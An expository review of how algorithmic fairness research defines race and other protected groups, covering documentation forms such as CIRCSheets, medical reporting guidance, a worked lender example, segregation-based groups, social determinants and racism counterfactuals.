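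Similarity is hard to define even when race isn't involved. Many people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and nothing happened would be much more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. Judea Pearl thinks people can agree about similarity because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's models depend partly on their position in society. For example, Nora and an admissions officer might disagree about which school she would have attended if she had not been Latina.

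The ninth question is what is lost by turning race into a variable. A column with the values "Latina" and "not Latina" leaves out Nora's skin colour, her family's country of origin and whether the admissions officer took her to be Latina. The last question is whether the chosen theory could hinder the fight against injustice. A university that decided there are no races and deleted the column would find discrimination harder to detect.

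The last question assumes that the effects of a theory of race are a reason to accept or reject it. Haslanger would agree, but someone who thinks races are biological populations might say that only the facts matter. The list also has no question about who assigned the label, although this can change the result of any test. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't apply their list to a real system.

### How people end up in a category

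Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, does ask who assigns the labels. Her form, called CIRCSheets, has 25 questions for people who build or use a dataset or model. They cover:

- the categories and the reasons for them;
- how people come to be in each category;
- the countries and settings in which others will use the data;
- how the categories treat multiracial people, and ethnic groups whose members belong to several races;
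- the developers' own backgrounds and whom they consulted.

Developers already use datasheets and model cards, which describe how someone made a dataset or model and what it is for. According to Mickel, these and similar forms don't cover how people come to be in racial categories. She gives the example of Australia, where "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. If an Australian dataset doesn't explain this, an American company could use it to test how a system treats Black Americans.

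Mickel fills in the form for the data behind the COMPAS risk scores. She can list the categories, but has to write "unclear" for who assigned them and whether defendants could choose more than one. She also can't say whether a Black Hispanic defendant would count as Black or Hispanic. People who use the data can see from the completed form that nobody has documented this information.

She also tries to show that vague categories affect predictions, but this is a weaker argument for the form than the Australian example. She trained six versions of a model that predicts reoffending, each on a different combination of racial groups. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, while accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%. But her percentages fit a test set of just 102 Hispanic defendants, so the best version was right about only three more of them than the worst.

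Mickel discussed the form with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, but she does not report a trial with developers. It is therefore unknown whether filling it in leads developers to choose better categories.

### Reporting rules in medicine

Medical journals offer better evidence about whether such rules work. The JAMA group of journals adopted the recommendations in *Updated Guidance on the Reporting of Race and Ethnicity* (Flanagin, Frey and Christiansen, 2021). Under these recommendations, researchers should say who identified each participant's race, where the categories came from, why they collected the information and which groups "other" includes.

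*Comparison of Reporting Race and Ethnicity in Medical Journals* (Flanagin, Cintron and colleagues, 2023) compared articles in three of the group's journals before and after the change. More of the later articles explained how researchers had determined race and defined the categories, but reporting did not improve significantly in other respects.

Rajeswaren, Croniger and colleagues (2025) give that summary in *Adherence to Updated Race and Ethnicity Reporting Guidance in Ophthalmology Journals*. They checked three leading eye journals two to three years after the guidance came out. Of the 285 articles that reported race or ethnicity, 32% said who had identified it and 41% said why the researchers had collected it. Half used an "other" category, but only 28% of those defined it. Only one of the three journals belongs to the JAMA group, so the low figures partly reflect journals that may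 not require authors to follow the guidance. In the same journals, the share of articles that confused race with ethnicity fell from 38% in 2019 to 19% in the new sample.

Even a researcher who follows reporting guidelines may not say what race is. *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors* covers 27 neuroscience journals, 21 of which give some guidance. Most of the guidelines require researchers to define their categories but don't explain how. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* goes a little further, asking developers of medical prediction tools to state the tool's goal, how they collected data on race, and why they merged any categories.

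How much a report should say about its groups depends on what it claims. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* tests whether language models can find missed diagnoses in the records of nine hospitals. It says that race came from patient registration records, lists the categories, and explains that race is used to describe the patients and to judge whether the findings apply elsewhere. That is probably enough for those purposes. If the hospitals claimed that the system treated Black patients fairly, readers would also need to know whether patients or clerks had chosen each patient's category.

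### A statement for a lender

None of these proposals addresses how a result would change under a different theory of the group. The example statement below does, using an invented lender and invented figures.

The lender works in a city where most Black residents live on the south side. The law allows the lender to ask applicants about their race. It sorts applicants into bands by income and debt. In every band, its system approves 80% of applicants from the north side and 50% from the south side, whatever their race. In every band, 60% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants live on the south side.

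| Item | The lender's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop refusing people because of disadvantages that housing segregation left behind |
| Constraint | In each band, approval rates for Black and white applicants may differ by at most 5 percentage points |
| Aspect of race that matters | Social position in this city, including where people live; appearance matters less, because the lender never sees applicants |
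| Who assigns the label | Applicants, who tick one or more boxes after the decision; anyone who ticks "Black" counts as Black, and the lender reports blank answers separately |
| What constitutes membership | African descent and the social position that usually goes with it here; neighbourhood is part of that position, but a Black person who moves north is still Black |
| What stays fixed, and why | Income and debt, because they affect whether people can repay; neighbourhood varies with race, because the constraint is meant to cover it |
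| Result | 62% of Black applicants and 74% of white applicants get loans; the gap is 12 points, so the system fails |
| Result under a rival account | If race is only ancestry and neighbourhood is a separate trait that lenders may consider, neighbourhood stays fixed too; the gap is 0, so the system passes |
| Evidence against the model | Neighbourhood makes no difference to how employers, schools and lenders treat Black residents; or people on the south side default much more often than people on the north side with the same income and debt |

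The two results come from the same decisions. For Black applicants, the approval rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%, and for white applicants it is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. This 12-point gap disappears when the lender compares people from the same side of the city.

The theory of race alone does not determine the result. A thin constructionist, who thinks neighbourhood is a consequence of race and not part of it, could still let neighbourhood vary because segregation was unjust, and would also find a gap of 12 points. Someone who shares the lender's theory could object to holding income fixed, since employers may have paid Black workers less. Both can see from the statement which line to dispute.

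The last line is the hardest to write because evidence can undermine a social model's factual claims more easily than its claim about what constitutes membership. The lender can check how often people default and how employers treat them, but a critic could accept all those facts and still say that neighbourhood is only a consequence of race.

Many lenders would have to change the line about labels. Dong and Wang note that US law often prevents financial institutions from collecting data on race and sex, so they have to estimate it. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people apply, and the lender estimates race only from which side of the city they live on. Each north-side applicant then has a one in three chance of being Black, and each south-side applicant three in four. Weighting applicants by these probabilities still gives approval rates of 62% for Black applicants and 74% for white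 applicants, because the system treats everyone on the same side alike. But if the system also approved Black applicants 10 points less often than white applicants from the same side, the true gap would be 22 points, and the lender would estimate it at only about 14.

The lender also couldn't reuse the statement for sex by changing one word. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one kind of discrimination to another should explain why it fits. For example, she notes that American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by gender. If 40% of the women and 40% of the men lived on the south side, both would have an approval rate of 68%, and letting neighbourhood vary would reveal no difference between them. Holding income fixed might also hide the main problem, if women earn less because they look after children.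 Wang accepts that some measures, such as wage gaps, work for many groups.

### Objections to writing it down

Stating a choice does not justify it. The lender could write down a bad theory and still use it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels people in a huge collection of web images, says that no set of racial categories can be objectively valid, but it closely follows the categories of earlier papers to be useful to other researchers. Similarly, most of the gender papers that used only two genders called this a limitation.

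Abdu and colleagues reply that people can't test or challenge a choice they can't see. They also think every justification should explain why the categories suit the setting, so "the data came that way" would not be a complete answer. Their reply is persuasive if a reviewer, regulator or rejected applicant can do something about a bad answer, but otherwise a statement may achieve little. Abdu and colleagues also warn that an organisation could choose whichever categories show equal treatment. The lender could guard against this by publishing everything except the results before it runs the test, so that it could not switch to the rival account after finding a gap of 12 points.

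People may also fill in forms without thinking. Mickel says her own form will be less useful if developers treat it as one more checklist. The eye journals suggest that this is a real risk. In them, 91% of the articles capitalised the names of racial groups, which a copy editor can do without the researchers' help, but only 32% said who had assigned people to those groups, which the researchers would have to find out.

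Questions that require a calculation, such as the gap under a rival account of the groups, are harder to answer with a stock phrase. They also take more work and data to answer, which is a reason to require answers only from organisations that claim to treat groups fairly.

Writing categories down may also lead people to treat them as fixed. Hanna and colleagues warn that using race as a single variable with a few values risks reifying it, or treating a human classification as a fixed part of nature. Andrus and Villeneuve add that collecting data on a group can misrepresent what it means to belong to it. A published statement could make these problems worse, because other organisations can copy it. Abdu and colleagues describe a paper that used skin type for reasons specific to face recognition, such as how cameras expose lighter skin. A later paper cited it as a precedent for using skin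 colour in place of race.

But categories can become fixed even when no one explains them, and people who copy them then can't tell whether the original reasons still apply. The lender's statement names a city and a purpose, so a lender elsewhere can see that it may not fit. It could also include a review date, in case the south side changes.

This reply partly conflicts with calls for standard rules. Rajeswaren and colleagues report that a committee of the US National Academies wants consistent guidelines across journals and disciplines, which would make studies easier to compare. Abdu and colleagues think different categories can be appropriate in different settings. The lender could accommodate both views by reporting approval rates in the official categories for regulators and in its own categories for the constraint.

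## Can fairness be defined by unjust processes instead of group membership?

The lender in the sample statement wanted to stop housing segregation from causing people to be denied loans. It compared Black and white applicants, so it had to define what makes someone Black. It could instead have defined the constraint in terms of segregation itself and given race a smaller role. Researchers have proposed several methods of this kind.

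### Groups inferred from segregation

Benthall and Haynes (2018), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, describe a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race reproduces racial inequality, but one that uses racial labels reinforces a classification they consider inherently unfair because it ranks people. They see race as a status that society assigns to people according to their bodies, class and ancestry. Society then separates people by this status, and the groups get unequal opportunities. The unequal results make the categories seem real, and the cycle repeats.

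Their remedy is to find the segregated groups without using racial labels:

1. Record yes-or-no features of each person that bear on appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the features for each neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that neighbourhoods are comparable.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods, which statisticians call the first principal component.
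4. Score each person on that combination, and choose a cut-off that divides people into two groups.
5. Use these groups as the protected attribute, A, in an ordinary fairness definition.

Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Immigrant parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 10% |

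Skin colour and income vary together, and the first principal component weights them 3 to 2. It gives no weight to having immigrant parents, because that feature varies less and is unrelated to the other two. A person with dark skin and a low income scores 5, one with only dark skin scores 3, and one with only a low income scores 2. With a cut-off of 4, the protected group contains only people with both features. A cut-off of 2.5 adds better-off people with dark skin, and a cut-off of 1 also adds poor people with light skin. The designer therefore still decides who is in the protected group by choosing the cut-off.

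The first step also relies on a theory of race. Benthall and Haynes choose appearance, class and ancestry because they think these lead people to assign a race. Someone who thinks race is ancestry would leave out class. If a designer added age, the procedure might separate student districts from retirement districts.

Benthall and Haynes did not implement the procedure. They suggest comparing its groups with the racial labels that people report or that others assign. If the two don't match, critics could argue that the system fails to address racial inequality. But Benthall and Haynes say a mismatch might also reveal a form of discrimination that is not yet politically recognised. Deciding between these interpretations requires some view of what race is.

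Hanna and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of racial labels but not with the remedy. People classify one another by race regardless of how segregated their city is, and a measure of housing segregation may not suit policing or employment. For example, an employer who rejects Black applicants on sight will also reject those who live in mixed neighbourhoods, but the inferred groups might not include them.

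Hanna and colleagues also expect people to interpret race-like groups as race. Benthall and Haynes discuss an example that supports this worry. Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity", which it inferred from the pages and posts they engaged with, and it insisted that this was not race. ProPublica found that advertisers could use the categories to exclude Black, Hispanic and Asian people from housing advertisements.

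### Counting groups without making them causes

In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) keep the usual labels, such as race and sex, but use them only to divide people into groups whose results an organisation compares. Their causal model contains conditions that the organisation can change, and does not include race or sex as a cause. It assumes only that a social category consists of a group of people, who may have no attributes in common.

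In one of their examples, a hiring committee gets too few applications from one gender and can host booths at career fairs. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men are eligible, and that the committee can afford one booth:

| Booth | Women who apply | Men who apply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Fair 1 | 12% | 28% | 16 points |
| Fair 2 | 16% | 21% | 5 points |

Fair 1 attracts 100 additional applicants and Fair 2 only 70, but Bynum and colleagues would choose Fair 2 because they aim to reduce the disparity. The committee has to estimate how many women and men would apply after each fair, but it doesn't have to imagine a woman as a man.

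This avoids Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating sex as a separable cause. The modeller must still avoid including two features that both help constitute the same category. The committee also has to decide beforehand that the gap is unfair, and its labels have to identify women and men accurately enough for the comparison to be valid.

### Conditions that people share

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, shift attention from people to the places and institutions around them. By structural injustice they mean circumstances in which social practices, social structures or the environment add to past injustice. They propose to measure it through social determinants, which are variables that meet three conditions:

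- the variable describes a context, such as a neighbourhood, and has the same value for everyone in it;
- social forces, such as policy or investment, largely explain why it differs between contexts;
- if it summarises data about individuals, nobody drew the boundaries of the contexts according to those individuals' characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area meets all three conditions. The postcode itself fails the second because it is only a label. Tang and colleagues note that one can improve the area's school funding but not its postcode. The area's racial composition also counts as a social determinant, but that of a historically "redlined" district does not, because the people who drew the redlining maps used race to set the boundaries.

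They suggest a counterpart to demographic parity, which compares contexts instead of groups. If S is a social determinant, such as an area's level of deprivation, one version would be

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s′)

The lender approved 80% of applicants from the north side and 50% from the south side. If the south side is the more deprived area, the system fails by 30 percentage points, and the lender can calculate this gap without knowing anyone's race.

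Measuring some determinants, such as an area's racial composition, still requires deciding who belongs to each race. Tang and colleagues also define a sensitive attribute, such as race, as "an intrinsic attribute of the individual". This definition is closer to an inherent-trait account than statistical fairness definitions require.

### A quota in two regions

Tang and colleagues use a model of college admissions to argue that policies based only on group membership can create new injustice. In the model, applicants come from a rich region and a poor region, and minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor one. Applicants from the rich region tend to be better prepared, but within each region preparation is unrelated to race. They include this last assumption to reject the essentialist idea that race determines learning ability, but it also leaves out discrimination within schools.

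Suppose 500 people from each region apply for 100 places. The minority applicants include 150 people from the poor region and 50 from the rich region. The college reserves 40 places for minority applicants, so it admits 20% of them and 7.5% of everyone else.

In Tang and colleagues' proof, the college admits each group at the same rate in both regions. A majority applicant from the poor region must therefore be in the top 7.5% there, and a minority applicant from the rich region must be in the top 20% there. If 30% of people in the rich region reach the score that the majority applicant needs, the minority applicant needs a higher score. If the regions become more equal and only 15% reach it, the majority applicant needs the higher score.

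The general condition compares how heavily the quota favours each group. Let η be the minority's share of places divided by its share of applicants, and let η′ be the same ratio for the majority. The majority applicant from the poor region faces the higher bar unless, for some score,

share of the rich region that reaches it ÷ share of the poor region that reaches it ≥ η ÷ η′

In this example, η ÷ η′ = 2 ÷ 0.75, or about 2.7. Tang and colleagues call the result a paradox because the quota is more likely to disadvantage these applicants as the original injustice declines.

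The paradox depends on the college admitting each group at equal rates in both regions, which is not among the theorem's stated assumptions. If the college instead used one cut-off for each group, majority applicants from the poor region would face the higher bar however unequal the regions were. The model therefore supports the common complaint that quotas disadvantage these applicants, but its support for the paradox is weaker.

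Tang and colleagues also examine top-percentage plans, such as the one at the University of Texas, which guarantees places to the top 10% of each high school class. Suppose the college used a single cut-off with no quota, and admitted 4% of applicants from the poor region and 16% from the rich one. It would admit 14 minority students. If it took the top 10% of each region instead, it would admit 20 without using anyone's race, though it would need to record race to know that the number had risen.

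The US Supreme Court ruled out racial quotas in 1978 and effectively ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, so a plan like this is practically relevant to American colleges.

### Incomes, mammograms and predictions

Tang and colleagues' data show how much people in the same group can differ. In California, the median annual income of Black women is $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. Some of this difference is expected because the index ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage.

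Tang and colleagues' medical example is less circular. They analysed about 54,000 breast screening records from a US health care system that uses the same screening guideline everywhere. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than white women in rich areas. They then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. Early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461 when women started screening at the ages typical of rich areas. The simulation doesn't show which changes would get women screened earlier, and Tang and colleagues say they make no causal claims about the barriers.

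They also trained models to predict income and enforced demographic parity by race. In one model, the overall racial gap in favourable predictions fell from 14.8 to 2.5 percentage points. But in the most deprived areas, the model still gave favourable predictions to 50% of Black people, 48% of white people and 38% of Asian people. Finding these gaps required data on each person's area and race, so the result supports adding social determinants to an audit, but not dropping race from it.

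One objection is that a social determinant S is just another protected attribute. This is hard to deny mathematically, since the parity formula is the same with S in place of the protected attribute A. Tang and colleagues reply that their purpose is different, because they want to find the conditions that produce advantage and disadvantage, including conditions that affect several groups alike.

Another objection is that the causal effect of race already includes the effects of neighbourhoods and schools. The reply is that changing a person's race in a model is not the same as changing a school's funding, and that a person's race is not a plausible cause of the pollution in an area. This is the stronger reply, because a government can act on funding and pollution.

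### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, apply a similar idea to the evidence a system uses. They compare two systems that direct police patrols. One uses historical crime data to predict where crime will occur, while the other finds suspects on cameras spread evenly across the city. Both may send more police to minority neighbourhoods. Loi and colleagues think the predictive system is less fair, because its evidence is informative only in a society shaped by injustice.

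Their test has four steps, which they apply to the predictive system as follows:

1. Identify why the evidence is informative. Past crime predicts future crime because segregation and lack of investment left some neighbourhoods with underfunded schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty.
2. Ask whether this mechanism is part of structural injustice. It is, because segregation was unjust.
3. Imagine a similar world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still be informative. Crime would probably be more evenly spread, so past locations would be poor predictors.
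4. Decide whether the evidence passes. It fails, because it would lose its value.

Camera footage passes because a camera would record an offence in any society. Historical crime data can pass too. Crowds at busy stations attract pickpockets, so past thefts there would predict future ones even in a just society. A police force that used one dataset for the whole city would therefore have to work out why crime was concentrated in each place.

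Failing the test doesn't rule out using the evidence. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution if the use is punitive, such as sending patrols. If it is supportive, such as improving street lighting, they count the failure as a further reason to act.

Loi and colleagues also consider a hospital that must allocate a scarce drug. If diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, a diagnosis of diabetes passes the test, even though injustice may have contributed to the patient's illness. Unstable housing fails the test, because it predicts poor results only because it makes it harder for patients to attend appointments or store medicine. The hospital could help with transport or housing instead of refusing the drug. The patient with diabetes may also feel wronged if she is refused the drug. Loi and colleagues accept that the refusal compounds an injustice, but point out that ignoring her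 diagnosis would not make the drug work better.

### If she were white, or if there were no racism

Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to a person had she belonged to another group. Loi and colleagues instead keep her group the same and imagine removing an unjust process. They argue that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't apply to this approach because it doesn't require separating race from the rest of a person's life.

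*Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* (2022), which draws on Disability Studies, argues that different counterfactual perspectives give systematically different causal quantities. For example, if a wheelchair user cannot enter a building because of its steps, one can ask whether she could enter if she could walk, or whether she could enter if the building had a ramp.

The size of the effect can also depend on whether we imagine changing an applicant's race or removing the discrimination. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants are equally qualified for 60 jobs, and a company hires 20 of the Black applicants and 40 of the white ones. If one Black applicant had been white, her chance of being hired would have been 40% instead of 20%, an increase of 20 percentage points. If the company had not discriminated and had still filled 60 jobs, it would have hired 30% of each group. Her chance would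 then have been only 10 points higher, and each white applicant's chance would have been 10 points lower.

In *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research*, Bell, Blackson and colleagues (2025) argue that asking what would happen if Black people were white leaves white privilege in place, so it can't show what would happen without racism. In their view, white Americans are not an untreated control group, because racism gives them advantages.

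*Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* focuses particularly on assimilation, where racism pushes people to become more like the white majority. Suppose another company hires 40% of its white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants who change their names and accents to fit in, but only 10% of the Black applicants who don't. If half of the Black applicants change, the company hires 25% of them, and the racial gap is 15 points. If all of them change, the gap is zero, and an analyst who varies race might conclude that it no longer affects hiring. But without racism, the applicants would not have had to change. That pressure harms them even if they are hired, just as the threat of dismissal harms employees who follow a dress code only to keep their jobs.

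Removing racism can be harder to specify than changing one person's race. The analyst could remove last year's discrimination, decades of segregation, or slavery, and without slavery many of today's applicants would not exist. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence about similar worlds. Without segregation, for example, a person's postcode would probably no longer predict whether they repay loans, while eyewitnesses could still describe what they saw. This reply works well for a test with a yes-or-no answer, but an estimate such as the 10 points above needs further assumptions, here that the company would still have filled 60 jobs.

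Researchers can also combine the two kinds of question. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022) suggests that estimating the effects of race can be a starting point for finding the mechanisms of racism, which policy can then change.

### Do these methods still need groups?

All these methods require someone to decide what is unjust. Loi and colleagues' test requires this decision in its second step, and Bynum and colleagues start from a disparity they already consider unfair.

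Some injustices can be described without mentioning a group. An underfunded school is arguably unjust to every child who attends it. But redlining was a racial injustice because of how officials treated the areas where Black people lived. Explaining this requires knowing whom officials regarded as Black at the time, but not whether a present-day loan applicant is Black, so Loi and colleagues' test can work without a race column. A programme to compensate the victims of redlining, however, would have to identify them or their descendants.

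Labels also help prevent abuse. Tang and colleagues warn of "proxy laundering", in which an organisation uses a social determinant as a legally acceptable substitute for race. Their safeguards include measuring how closely the determinant correlates with protected attributes, which requires data on those attributes. They would also generally allow social determinants only in audits, not in decisions about individuals.

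Anti-discrimination law still names groups. Hanna and colleagues list the protected classes in the United States as race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann report that some Supreme Court Justices define disparate treatment (treating people differently because of such a characteristic) as an outcome caused by race. Suppose that in both rich and poor areas, an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 20% of an equal number of Black applicants. The overall hiring rate is 40% in each area, so the employer satisfies parity between areas, but a rejected Black applicant could still have a strong complaint.

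*How I Would have been Differently Treated* includes group membership in its definition of discrimination. Under that definition, a person suffers discrimination only if her treatment fails a test much like counterfactual fairness. Someone who accepts this definition could still use Loi and colleagues' test, or social determinants, to identify other injustices. Tang and colleagues similarly treat unfairness as broader than discrimination, and say their approach complements causal fairness definitions.
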